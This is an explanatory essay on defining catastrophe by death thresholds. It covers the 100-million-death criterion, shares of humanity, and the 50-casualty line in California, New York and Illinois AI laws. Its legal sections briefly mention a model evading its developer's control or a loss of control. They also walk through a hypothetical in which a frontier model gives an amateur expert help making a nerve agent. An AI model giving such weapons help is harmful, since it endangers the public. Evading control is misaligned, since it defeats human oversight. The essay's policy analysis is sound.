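# Defining catastrophic risk by a number of deaths, and the 100-million-life criterion in AI policy

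## What a catastrophe threshold is and what it is used for

A catastrophe threshold is the level of harm at which an event counts as a catastrophe. Most thresholds in use are death thresholds, which are set as a number of deaths, sometimes alongside an amount of financial damage. Researchers who study pandemics, nuclear war and other global dangers have used such numbers since at least the 1990s. More recently, legislators have written them into laws on artificial intelligence (AI), because when they place special duties on the makers of the most powerful AI models, they have to specify which dangers those duties cover.

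Catastrophe thresholds vary widely. California's AI law, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure. In research on global risks, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) treats 10 million deaths as a clear case of a global catastrophe. Some researchers who study human extinction have a rough cut-off of 100 million in mind. Under the 100-million criterion, a catastrophe involves at least 100 million human deaths or another kind of harm that people judge to be equally bad. The Global Challenges Foundation notes in *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* that some definitions require an event to kill or seriously harm more than 10 percent of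 humanity. That is over 800 million people today, some 16 million times the Californian figure.

### Catastrophes and catastrophic risks

A catastrophe is an event, and a catastrophic risk is the chance of one. Risk always has two parts, how bad the event would be and how likely it is. Baum (2009), in a review of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, gives the usual formula, in which risk is probability multiplied by magnitude. With deaths as the measure of magnitude, and with several possible outcomes, the products add up to the expected deaths:

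expected deaths = (probability of outcome 1 × deaths in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × deaths in outcome 2) + …

A death threshold applies to the magnitude of an outcome, regardless of its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 million deaths and the certain loss of 1 million people both amount to 1 million expected deaths, but only the first includes an outcome that meets the 100-million criterion. Baum accordingly describes global catastrophic risks as those of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability.

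A catastrophic risk can exist even when no catastrophe is coming. Bostrom and Cirkovic give the example of asteroids. Suppose no large asteroid is heading for Earth. Astronomers do not know this until they have mapped every threatening orbit, so given what they know, there is still a risk, and it is reasonable to spend money on it.

The American AI laws define catastrophic risk and leave readers to infer what counts as a catastrophe. In California, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to an incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. (A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more computing power than a legal limit, here 10^26 operations.) The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help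 with a biological weapon. A developer's work can therefore pose a catastrophic risk even if nobody has been hurt. The definition gives exact numbers for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material", so it does not establish whether a chance of one in ten thousand is enough.

### Global and existential catastrophes

Bostrom and Cirkovic use the term "global catastrophe" loosely for an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. They include a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escapes it, but exclude one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake. They left the range between these figures vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. Later interpretations differed. Baum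 took the definition to mean roughly 10 million deaths or more, but nine years later he and Barrett described it as a range starting at 10,000.

Bostrom and Cirkovic also sort risks on two qualitative scales, scope and intensity. Scope ranges from one person to a locality, the globe, and all future generations. Intensity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to terminal, which includes both death and a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A global catastrophic risk has at least global scope and at least endurable intensity. A catastrophe on these scales need not kill anyone, and their candidates include worldwide tyranny and economic collapse.

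Using the two scales can classify an event differently from using the death toll alone. The same pages list the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward as past global catastrophes because of the number who died, though each overwhelmingly affected one country. The Global Challenges Foundation expects a global catastrophic risk to affect people on several continents, so neither would easily qualify under its definition.

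An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. An asteroid that killed everyone would be both a global and an existential catastrophe. The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, since the survivors rebuilt and the population kept growing. Bostrom has elsewhere described a catastrophe that is existential but not global, which he calls plateauing. Progress stops permanently at a level perhaps somewhat above today's but far below what was possible. Nobody has to die or become poorer, but humanity loses most of its potential. Definitions based on lost potential start from cases like this.

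Definitions differ on whether catastrophic risks include existential ones. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as the worst subset of global catastrophic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, treats the two as separate. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects about 10 percent of the world's population and allows eventual recovery, and an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent, that figure includes the chance of extinction under the first definition but excludes it under the second.

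### Five jobs for a definition

The oldest use of a catastrophe threshold is to define a field of research. Bostrom and Cirkovic had to explain why one book should cover volcanoes, tyrannies and runaway scientific experiments, and their reasons were mostly practical. Large asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere, so studying them requires much of the same climate science. In many kinds of disaster, much of the harm comes later, when social order breaks down. Attention and money are also scarce, and unless someone compares the risks, the fashionable ones will get everything. For this purpose the boundary can be imprecise, because it matters little whether a disaster with 2 million deaths falls inside it. The definition doesn't even need a number. Willis and colleagues (2024) refer only to incidents grave enough to harm or set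 back human civilization at a global scale in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report from the research institute RAND that responds to a 2022 act of Congress requiring an assessment of such risks over the next 30 years.

Forecasting questions need a stricter definition, because forecasters have to know what would make the answer "yes". A bet that used Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition could not be settled if a disaster killed 2 million people. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Its questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years, so it is clear what the superforecasters' median estimate of 1.8 percent for a biological catastrophe by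 2100 refers to. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has asked about a fall in world population of at least 10 percent within five years. That is less likely, because as long as births outnumber ordinary deaths, a disaster has to kill more than a tenth of humanity to reduce the population by a tenth.

The AI laws use the definition to set a reporting duty. California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York allows 72 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, but also some events that don't depend on the threshold of 50 casualties, such as a loss of control over a model that causes a single death or injury. Company staff need a test they can apply a day or two after something has gone wrong, when they have only some of the facts.

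A definition can also serve as a legal trigger, a condition that must hold before a duty or a government power applies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, repeats the figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill was in committee and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

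A legislature can instead write the restraint into the statute, as New York first did. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or causing damage of $1 billion or more. The amended act lowered the casualty threshold and dropped the ban, but kept transparency and reporting duties.

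The remaining use of a threshold is to help hold a company to its own commitments. Both state laws require large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, which are the model abilities it treats as signs of a severe risk. The number of deaths only defines which outcomes the company should worry about. The company decides which abilities could lead to those outcomes and what it will do when a model shows one. If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

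A threshold that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another. Suppose a frontier model gives expert help to someone who releases a nerve agent in a railway station, and 60 people die. Under California's threshold of 50 deaths, the developer must report the incident, and the state learns early that models can give this kind of help. If the reporting duty began at 10 million deaths, the developer could keep quiet about this attack and many worse ones. But a threshold of 50 would be too low for the study of global catastrophes, because it would include airliner crashes and ferry sinkings.

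### The main definitions

Similar figures in the table below can measure different things. The tournament's threshold is a tenth of humanity killed, while the Global Challenges Foundation counts people killed or seriously harmed, and Grey and Segerie count people affected. These differences can change whether an event qualifies. Grey and Segerie list the 1918 pandemic as a catastrophe, with 50 to 100 million deaths, but it would not have met the tournament's threshold because it killed between 3 and 6 percent of the world's population of about 1.8 billion. Among researchers who count only deaths, Atkinson set the threshold at a quarter of humanity in 1999, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set it at a tenth in 2016.

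| Author or body | Year | Number | Money equivalent | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | 1999 | 25% of humanity killed | None | Research field |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 2008 | 10,000 deaths: no; 10 million: yes; vague between | $10 billion: no; $10 trillion: yes | Research field |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 2016 | 10% of humanity killed | None | Research field |
| Some researchers on existential risk (the 100-million criterion) | No single date | At least 100 million deaths | No sum; an equivalent harm counts | Research field |
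| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | None | Forecasting question |
| Metaculus | Undated | World population down by at least 10% in five years or less | None | Forecasting question |
| Willis and colleagues | 2024 | None; harm that sets back civilization at a global scale | None | Research field, for a government assessment |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Undated | Sometimes more than 10% of humanity killed or seriously harmed | None | Research field |
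| Grey and Segerie | 2025 | About 10% of humanity affected, with recovery possible | None | Research field |
| New York, original RAISE Act, as described by Cooley | 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | Ban on deployment, since dropped |
| California, SB 53, text in AGORA | 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage | Reporting duty; company's own promise |
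| New York State Senate, amended RAISE Act | 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage | Reporting duty; company's own promise |
| U.S. House of Representatives, FRONTIER Act (bill) | 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage | Government intervention; reporting duty; company's own promise |

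## The case for a high line: 100 million deaths or a tenth of humanity

### Where the high numbers come from

One of the first high death thresholds came from research on asteroids. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a quarter of humanity. They wanted to know how large an asteroid or comet has to be before it endangers people everywhere. Atkinson used the same share six years later.

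For an impact on land, they estimated how many people the explosion alone would kill. The area that a blast flattens grows with its energy raised to the power of two-thirds. Multiplying that area by the average number of people per hectare of land gives:

average deaths from the blast = 2,000 × (energy in megatons)^(2/3)

In 1908 an object from space exploded over Tunguska, in Siberia, with the energy of 10 to 20 million tons of TNT (10 to 20 megatons). Explosions of that size would kill about 14,000 people on average, although most, like that one, would happen over uninhabited land. For an impact of 500,000 megatons, the formula gives nearly 13 million deaths.

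Morrison and colleagues' best estimate, however, was that an impact of at least about 500,000 megatons would throw enough fine dust into the stratosphere to cool the whole world by a few degrees for many months. Crops would fail, and few countries store a year's worth of food. At their threshold of a quarter of humanity, then about 1.4 billion people, hunger would kill roughly a hundred times as many people as the blast. They expected such a disaster to destabilize modern civilization but not to threaten human extinction.

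Their threshold therefore has a physical basis, because it separates impacts that devastate a region from impacts that starve people on every continent. But their calculation doesn't justify choosing an exact share of 25 percent rather than 15 or 40. They warned that the energy needed could be ten times higher or lower, that the change from regional to global damage might be gradual, and that nobody knew how well societies would withstand the shock.

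In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic offered their much smaller figure of 10 million deaths only as an example, so a disaster with 1 million might qualify too. Later researchers went back to shares of the population. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) set the line at a tenth of humanity. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) also used a tenth, but added "severe damage on a similar scale" so that a disaster with fewer deaths could count. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey of international treaties and organizations, covered any risk that could plausibly lead to the loss of 10 percent or more of the world's population.

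### The 100-million criterion, clause by clause

The 100-million criterion falls between Bostrom and Cirkovic's example and the 10 percent threshold. A hundred million people are about 1.2 percent of the 8.3 billion alive today. The figure is a convention, and none of the AI laws and bills described above uses it. There are good arguments for a threshold of about this size, but they would support 80 million or 150 million equally well. (Whether that is a reason to do without a threshold is a separate dispute.)

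Each part of the rule, "at least 100 million human deaths or an equivalent harm", affects what qualifies.

"At least" sets a minimum but no maximum, so the criterion covers both a war that kills 100 million people and the extinction of all 8.3 billion. Small differences between estimates can also determine whether a disaster qualifies. If historians think a disaster killed between 80 and 120 million people, anyone who applies the criterion has to decide which figure in that range to use.

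"Human deaths" excludes the serious injuries that California and New York count alongside deaths, the deaths of animals, and people who are never born because their parents died young. The term does not specify which deaths to attribute to an event. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) cites models in which a regional war with 100 nuclear weapons puts 2 billion people at risk of starvation, although it warns that the estimate might be pessimistic. Many of the dead would starve far from the fighting, months or years later. The war would probably not meet the criterion if only deaths from blast, fire and radiation counted, but could easily meet it if famine deaths counted too.

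The criterion also lacks a time limit. The World Health Organization attributes about 100 million deaths in the twentieth century to tobacco, and most people would hesitate to call smoking a single catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic faced the same difficulty when they listed past disasters with more than 10 million deaths. They wrote that the length of the list depends on how one separates one misfortune from another and from chronic conditions. Forecasters dealt with this by requiring the deaths to fall within five years. Applying the 100-million criterion to a real case requires a similar limit.

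The phrase "or an equivalent harm" extends the criterion to catastrophes that kill few people, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. It also makes the criterion less precise, because somebody has to judge which harms are as bad as 100 million deaths, and people disagree about how to do that. But without the phrase, the criterion would exclude some of the outcomes that existential risk researchers fear most.

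### Five disasters and three thresholds

Five well-known disasters show how high these thresholds are. All the death tolls are estimates, and some are very uncertain.

Farquhar, who co-wrote the 2016 report, said in HuffPost that the Black Death may have killed nearly one in six of all people on Earth. The world had perhaps 400 million inhabitants in the 1340s, which would mean somewhat under 70 million deaths. Popular accounts sometimes go up to 200 million, or about half of humanity. That is hard to reconcile with the Global Priorities Project, which found no event in the last few thousand years that killed more than 20 percent of the world's population.

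Estimates for the 1918 influenza usually run from 50 to 100 million deaths, though one reconstruction comes to about 17 million. Estimates for the Second World War run from about 60 to 85 million, including deaths from famine and disease. Estimates for the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 run from about 15 to 55 million, with many near 30 million. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including deaths caused by the disruption around the disease. Totals that include later years are higher.

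The last column of the table shows how many people would die if a disaster killed the same share of today's population.

| Disaster | Deaths | Share of humanity at the time | At least 10 million? | At least 100 million? | At least 10%? | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | Just under 70 million | About 17% | Yes | Probably not | Yes | About 1.4 billion |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 50–100 million | 3–6% | Yes | Only at the top of the range | No | 230–460 million |
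| Second World War | 60–85 million | 3–4% | Yes | No | No | 220–310 million |
| Famine in China, 1959–1961 | 15–55 million | 0.5–2% | Yes | No | No | 40–150 million |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | About 15 million | 0.2% | Yes | No | No | About 16 million |

All five disasters killed more than 10 million people. Only the influenza could reasonably be said to have killed 100 million, and only on the highest estimate. Only the Black Death killed at least 10 percent of humanity. Farquhar believes that the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century killed a similar share, but some historians think its toll was far smaller. None of the five came near the threshold of a quarter of humanity that Morrison et al. and Atkinson used.

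Whether the Second World War or the Black Death was the larger disaster depends on the measure. The war probably killed as many people as the plague or more, but the plague killed roughly five times as large a share of humanity. Applied literally, the 100-million criterion would not count the Black Death as a catastrophe, because the world's population in the fourteenth century was too small for the plague's death toll to reach 100 million. In the sixth century, when about 200 million people were alive, a disaster would have had to kill half of humanity to qualify.

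The result also changes if the criterion is read as 1.2 percent of humanity, the share that 100 million people make up now. The Black Death and the Second World War then meet the criterion, as does the 1918 influenza on the usual estimates. The Chinese famine meets it only on the higher estimates. Read this way, the 100-million criterion covers disasters on the scale of a world war, which is probably close to what most people mean by a global catastrophe.

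Thresholds based on a share of the population, like those based on a number of deaths, are hard to apply when the deaths are spread over a long period. After Europeans reached the Americas, epidemics, war and forced labour killed perhaps 55 million people over about a century, a tenth of humanity by some estimates. By those estimates, the deaths reach the 10 percent threshold if they are counted as one event. Under a five-year limit, they count as a series of smaller disasters, none of which reaches it.

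### Why set the threshold so high?

The best reason for a high threshold is that people can usually contain smaller disasters with help from outside. When an earthquake destroys a city, the rest of the country sends doctors, food and engineers, and other countries can do the same when a whole country is in trouble. This works only if the disaster has left enough places unharmed to send help. The impact winter that Morrison and colleagues describe would leave every country short of food at once, and governments that normally send grain abroad would be trying to feed their own people. The Global Challenges Foundation similarly writes that no country can protect its citizens from a global catastrophic risk by acting alone.

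About 60 million people die in a normal year. A disaster that killed 10 million in a year would add about a sixth to that number, and COVID-19 showed that hospitals, food supplies and governments can mostly keep going under that sort of pressure, though with great harm. A disaster that killed 100 million in a year would raise deaths to more than two and a half times their normal level. Losing a tenth of humanity would equal almost fourteen years of ordinary deaths.

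Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe a series of defences against extinction. People prevent most harmful processes from starting, because they avoid or discourage whatever hurts them. If prevention fails, they respond, and usually stop the damage before it becomes global. If the response fails too, survivors may still rebuild, since people live in many places and some are isolated or have years of stored food. A severe global catastrophe has got past both prevention and response. It may have been too large from the start, as with a big asteroid, or have spread faster than people could react, as a pandemic can.

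On this account, a death toll above a high threshold is a rough sign that the first two defences have failed, which explains why a researcher might want a separate category for such disasters. It doesn't explain why the threshold should be 100 million, because Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe the level in words, as one that might threaten the future of civilization. They also recommend spending on all three defences in most cases, so a government that took their advice would put a lot of effort into stopping small outbreaks, most of which would never have come close to killing 100 million people.

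The usual institutions can also fail in disasters that kill fewer than 100 million people. The Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in Cambodia in the late 1970s, about a fifth or more of the population, and no outside help stopped the killing until Vietnam invaded. In the Chinese famine, the government that should have relieved the starvation was causing much of it through its own policies. Defenders of a high threshold can accept this, because they claim only that institutions are likely to fail when deaths reach 100 million, not that people are safe below that number. But these cases show that a high threshold is a poor test of whether institutions are coping.

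#### Scarce attention

A high threshold may also help direct scarce attention to worldwide risks, which countries tend to neglect. The Global Priorities Project argues that reducing a worldwide risk benefits every country, including those that pay nothing, so each country has a motive to leave the spending to others. That motive is weaker for a local flood, because the country that builds the flood barrier gets most of the benefit.

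Rhodes and Kemp's survey, first written in 2019, compares the resources behind the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The organization that oversees the chemical weapons ban had around 500 staff and a yearly budget of about 70 million euros. The biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no system for checking whether countries complied. Yet a biological weapon that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than a chemical one, which affects only those who come into contact with it. Anyone who ranked the two by their worst outcomes would have expected the biological weapons treaty to have the larger staff.

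A definition by itself can't correct that. Countries failed to agree on inspections for the biological weapons treaty in the early 2000s, and a stricter definition of "catastrophe" would not have changed that. But a high threshold can give a small group of specialists a clear subject. Rhodes and Kemp could survey nuclear weapons, volcanoes, pandemics and AI and report that no central body coordinated the response to them, a gap that would have been much harder to see with a threshold of 50 deaths.

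Research on asteroids gives some support for starting with the largest events. Morrison and colleagues estimated that an impact at their threshold happens about once in 500,000 years. If it killed 1.4 billion people, that would average about 2,800 deaths a year. An explosion like Tunguska happens every few centuries and kills about 14,000 people on average, or fewer than 100 a year. They therefore advised astronomers to find the largest objects first. But their advice is based on expected deaths, so they could have reached it without a threshold. For a danger where small events kill more people in total than large ones, the same calculation would favor starting with the small events.

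#### Keeping the word for rare events

A high threshold also keeps "catastrophe" from covering every serious disaster. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of events that reach 10 million deaths, which they called very partial, includes the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the famines in British India, Stalin's rule, both world wars and probably the Mongol conquests. An official who hears that a risk is catastrophic in this sense learns that it is grave, but she can't tell whether to plan for something her country has survived before or for something outside anyone's experience. If the threshold is 100 million deaths, she knows that the risk is of something deadlier than the second world war.

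The weakness of this argument is that people may not think well about such numbers. In a chapter on errors of judgment in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Yudkowsky writes that figures such as 500 million deaths seem to make people think differently. Someone who would never hurt a child may hear about human extinction and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. If he is right, researchers who reserve the word "catastrophic" for enormous disasters may find that their audience treats the subject as a story. His observation applies most clearly to extinction, and he offers it only as an impression, but it is a reason to describe a risk of 100 million deaths in terms of the people and places it would affect, whatever threshold one uses.

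### A count or a share

The thresholds of 100 million deaths and 10 percent of humanity are equal only when the world population is 1 billion, as it was in about 1800. The 10 percent threshold was lower than 100 million deaths before then and has been higher since. It will keep rising as long as the population grows. If the population peaks in the 2080s at a little over 10 billion, as the United Nations projects, a disaster will then have to kill more than a billion people to meet the 10 percent threshold.

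The moral argument for using a number of deaths rather than a share of humanity is that a person's death is no less bad because more people are alive elsewhere. Suppose a pandemic kills 500 million people. In 1930, when the world had about 2 billion inhabitants, that would have been a quarter of humanity and a catastrophe on any of these definitions. Today it would be 6 percent, more than 300 million deaths short of the 10 percent threshold, even though the victims would lose just as much and as many families would grieve.

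If the reason for caring about global catastrophes is that humanity might not recover, a threshold set as a share of the population is more relevant than a fixed number of deaths. Survivors have to grow food, care for the sick, and keep power stations and water supplies running, and how well they manage depends partly on how many of them there are for each person who has died. A loss of 50 million people left the world of 1918 with about 35 survivors for every death, whereas the same loss in the 1340s would have left seven.

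It is uncertain how close the loss of a tenth of humanity would bring civilization to collapse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe's population. The population took well over a century to recover, but kingdoms, churches and universities carried on, and historians would not call what happened the collapse of a civilization. That counts against the idea that societies break down once a tenth of their people have died. A modern economy might be more fragile, because cities today depend on distant farms, fuel and spare parts in a way medieval villages did not. But it might also be sturdier, because it has more knowledge and far more wealth. The Global Priorities Project stayed neutral on whether society would recover from all but the most severe catastrophes, and there is too little evidence to be confident either way.

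A percentage of world population can also hide where the deaths occur. The United States and the European Union together have just under 800 million inhabitants, slightly less than 10 percent of humanity. If they all died, the world would lose many of its hospitals, banks, research laboratories and food exporters, and it is very hard to believe that the remaining countries would carry on as before. The United States alone has about 4 percent of the world's people. A rule that counts only deaths and sets the line at 10 percent would exclude both cases, which is a good reason to include severe damage on a similar scale, as Rhodes, Baum and colleagues did.

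If a high threshold is meant to identify disasters that the rest of the world could not absorb, then 10 percent of humanity is too high at today's population, and 100 million deaths is a better choice. It is low enough to include the loss of a large country and high enough to exclude every disaster since 1945. A share of the population works better for comparing disasters across centuries, because the ancient world had so few people that even a devastating disaster could fall below a fixed count. A researcher who wants one rule for both purposes could use whichever threshold is lower, 100 million deaths or a tenth of humanity. Both the Black Death and the death of everyone in the United States today would then qualify.

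### Learning about events that almost never happen

The drawback of a threshold that excludes nearly everything in recorded history is that it leaves few cases to learn from. People learn to manage fires, floods and plane crashes by studying past ones. With only one or two examples in a thousand years, there are no useful averages, forecasters can't check their past predictions, and emergency services have nothing to practise on. The Global Priorities Project concedes part of this, saying it is very difficult to know how civilization would respond to losing more than a fifth of its people.

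Asteroid impacts show that people can estimate the risk of a catastrophe they have never experienced. Nobody in recorded history has seen an impact large enough to cause a worldwide famine, but Morrison and colleagues could estimate how often one happens from the Moon's craters, which record about 3 billion years of impacts and show how common objects of each size are. To estimate the damage, they used smaller events: the flattened forest at Tunguska for the area that a blast destroys, and the 1815 eruption of Tambora for a rough idea of how a moderate amount of dust affects the climate. They were most uncertain when extrapolating from regional crop losses to a worldwide loss of harvests.

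Nuclear war is a harder case. The Global Priorities Project cites a model in which a war with 4,000 weapons lowers global temperatures by about 8°C and makes it impossible to grow food for four to five years. This estimate has some basis in the physics of smoke and sunlight, but no such war has ever happened to check it against, and the report stresses that the effects on the climate are very uncertain. The chance of such a war is even less certain. Farquhar mentions that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "between one in three and even". Historians can learn from near misses of that kind how leaders and warning systems behave under pressure, even when no one has died.

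Splitting a disaster into stages makes more of the evidence usable. For a pandemic, the calculation might look like this:

chance that an outbreak kills 100 million = (chance that it escapes local control) × (chance that it then kills 100 million)

Suppose one outbreak in 20 escapes local control, and one in 50 of those goes on to kill 100 million people. Any given outbreak then has a one in 1,000 chance of killing that many. Outbreaks are common enough for health agencies to measure how often local control fails, and to lower that rate. They have much less evidence about how likely a disease that escapes control is to kill 100 million people, but separating the two probabilities lets researchers focus on the uncertain one.

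The method has a limit, because the largest disasters may differ in kind from smaller ones. Natural diseases that kill quickly tend to spread poorly, since patients die before they infect many others. The Global Priorities Project warns that biotechnology may allow people to design a pathogen without that trade-off. Even careful statistics based only on natural outbreaks would then underestimate the danger.

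Bostrom and Cirkovic defend the study of risks that nobody can measure well. They note that no rigorous method can give the probability of a biological attack by terrorists in the next decade, or of a global totalitarian regime before the end of the century. In their view, limiting research to dangers with good data would leave out many of the largest ones. They see a continuous range from well-understood risks, such as asteroids, to speculative ones. This is a fair reason to study poorly understood risks, but not to trust any particular estimate of them, and a high threshold brings in more risks with weak estimates.

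One advantage of a threshold of 100 million deaths over a threshold at extinction is that the historical record provides better evidence of how often such disasters happen. Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so humanity's survival until now is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely. Cirkovic discusses this effect in his chapter of the same book. A disaster that killed 100 million people today would leave billions of witnesses, and even in the Middle Ages there would have been survivors to write about one that killed a third of humanity. The rarity of such events in the historical record is therefore evidence that they were rare, though it is little help in estimating the danger from technologies that did not exist at the time.

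All of these methods work least well for AI. Rhodes and Kemp included it in their survey because some uses of it might plausibly kill a tenth of humanity, but AI has no record like the Moon's craters from which to estimate how often that happens. The available evidence comes from smaller accidents, misuse that somebody stopped in time, and tests of what a model can do. Researchers who define a catastrophe as 100 million deaths still need this evidence, so they depend on someone keeping records of events that killed fifty people or none.

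## The case for a low line: fifty casualties or a billion dollars in AI law

American lawmakers have begun to require records of this kind. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The 100-million-life criterion is about two million times higher than the casualty figure. Supporters of the low threshold need only show that it is a sensible point at which to require companies to tell the government and the public about a danger, not that 50 casualties endanger civilization.

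### From "mass casualties" to more than 50 people

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, set no number of casualties, so a court would have had to decide how many were enough. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, dealt with "critical harms". According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, these were mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a short list of causes, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", much as the 100-million criterion allows for an equivalent harm. An early version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed likewise gave exact sums for damage but used only the phrase "mass casualties" for people.

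Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and applied strict standards even to their most basic uses. None of his stated reasons concerned the number of casualties.

By July 2025 the same senator's next bill, SB 53, had a threshold of more than 100 people. In its analysis of the bill that month, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "high threshold" that would capture "only the most dire situations". But the amendments at the end of the same document change 100 to 50. When the committee analysed the bill again in September, the figure was 50 and the analysis no longer included the remark about a high threshold.

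Neither analysis gives a reason for the change. The July analysis explains the main amendments at length, from independent audits to a 24-hour deadline for emergencies, but omits this one. The September analysis lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. The lower number isn't among them, as one would expect, since it widened the law. The change may have been part of a general effort in July to strengthen the bill, but that is a guess.

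New York's recorded reason for adopting the figure concerned the clarity of the law, not the number of casualties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, with its threshold of 100 or more people, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that works in both states benefits from applying one definition, whether or not 50 is a better number than 100.

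Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). The bill's thresholds are the same as California's (Illinois General Assembly). In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two, though the firm includes fraud, which California and New York leave out, in its list of crimes. Two other Illinois bills set higher thresholds, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* at 100 or more people and the other at more than 100.

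The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress as H.R. 9925 in July 2026, repeats California's figures and most of its wording. The number 50 in three state laws and a federal bill therefore seems to come from one unexplained amendment in Sacramento. That number is unlikely to change soon. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

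### One attack, tested against the definition

Suppose a company's testers find that its new frontier model can help an amateur avoid the mistakes that usually ruin attempts to make a nerve agent. The company then releases the model with weak safeguards. A man with no training in chemistry uses its advice to make the agent and releases it in a crowded theatre, where 12 people die and 45 suffer lasting nerve damage.

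California's definition, as reproduced by AGORA, first requires a "foreseeable and material risk". The company could foresee this one, because its own testers had described it. It is harder to say whether the risk was material, since the act does not define the word. Lawyers usually call a fact material if it is important enough to affect a decision. A company that knew what its model could do would struggle to argue that the danger was too small to consider.

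The developer's work on the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. The man chose the target and bought the ingredients, but he could not have made the agent without the model, and that is probably enough. If the model had only repeated instructions from a published book, the risk would fall outside the law, which excludes information available in much the same form without an AI model. This exclusion fits the advice of the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto. According to the committee, the group wanted lawmakers to ask whether AI models pose risks beyond those society already accepts from older technologies, such as search engines.

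The law adds deaths and serious injuries together, so the casualties come to 57, and an attack could qualify without killing anyone. The committee's summary shortens the threshold to "more than 50 deaths", which makes it sound higher than it is. The act does not define "serious injury", which could matter a great deal after a chemical attack, when many victims have symptoms that pass within days.

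Damage to intangible property counts towards the alternative threshold of $1 billion, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. (Treating $1 billion and 50 casualties as alternatives implies a price for a life, which is a problem of its own.)

The man released the agent once, in one place, so the harm came from a single incident. The model's part in it also has to fall into one of these groups:

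- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Help with a nerve agent is in the first group. The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government does not apply here, so the theatre attack meets the whole definition.

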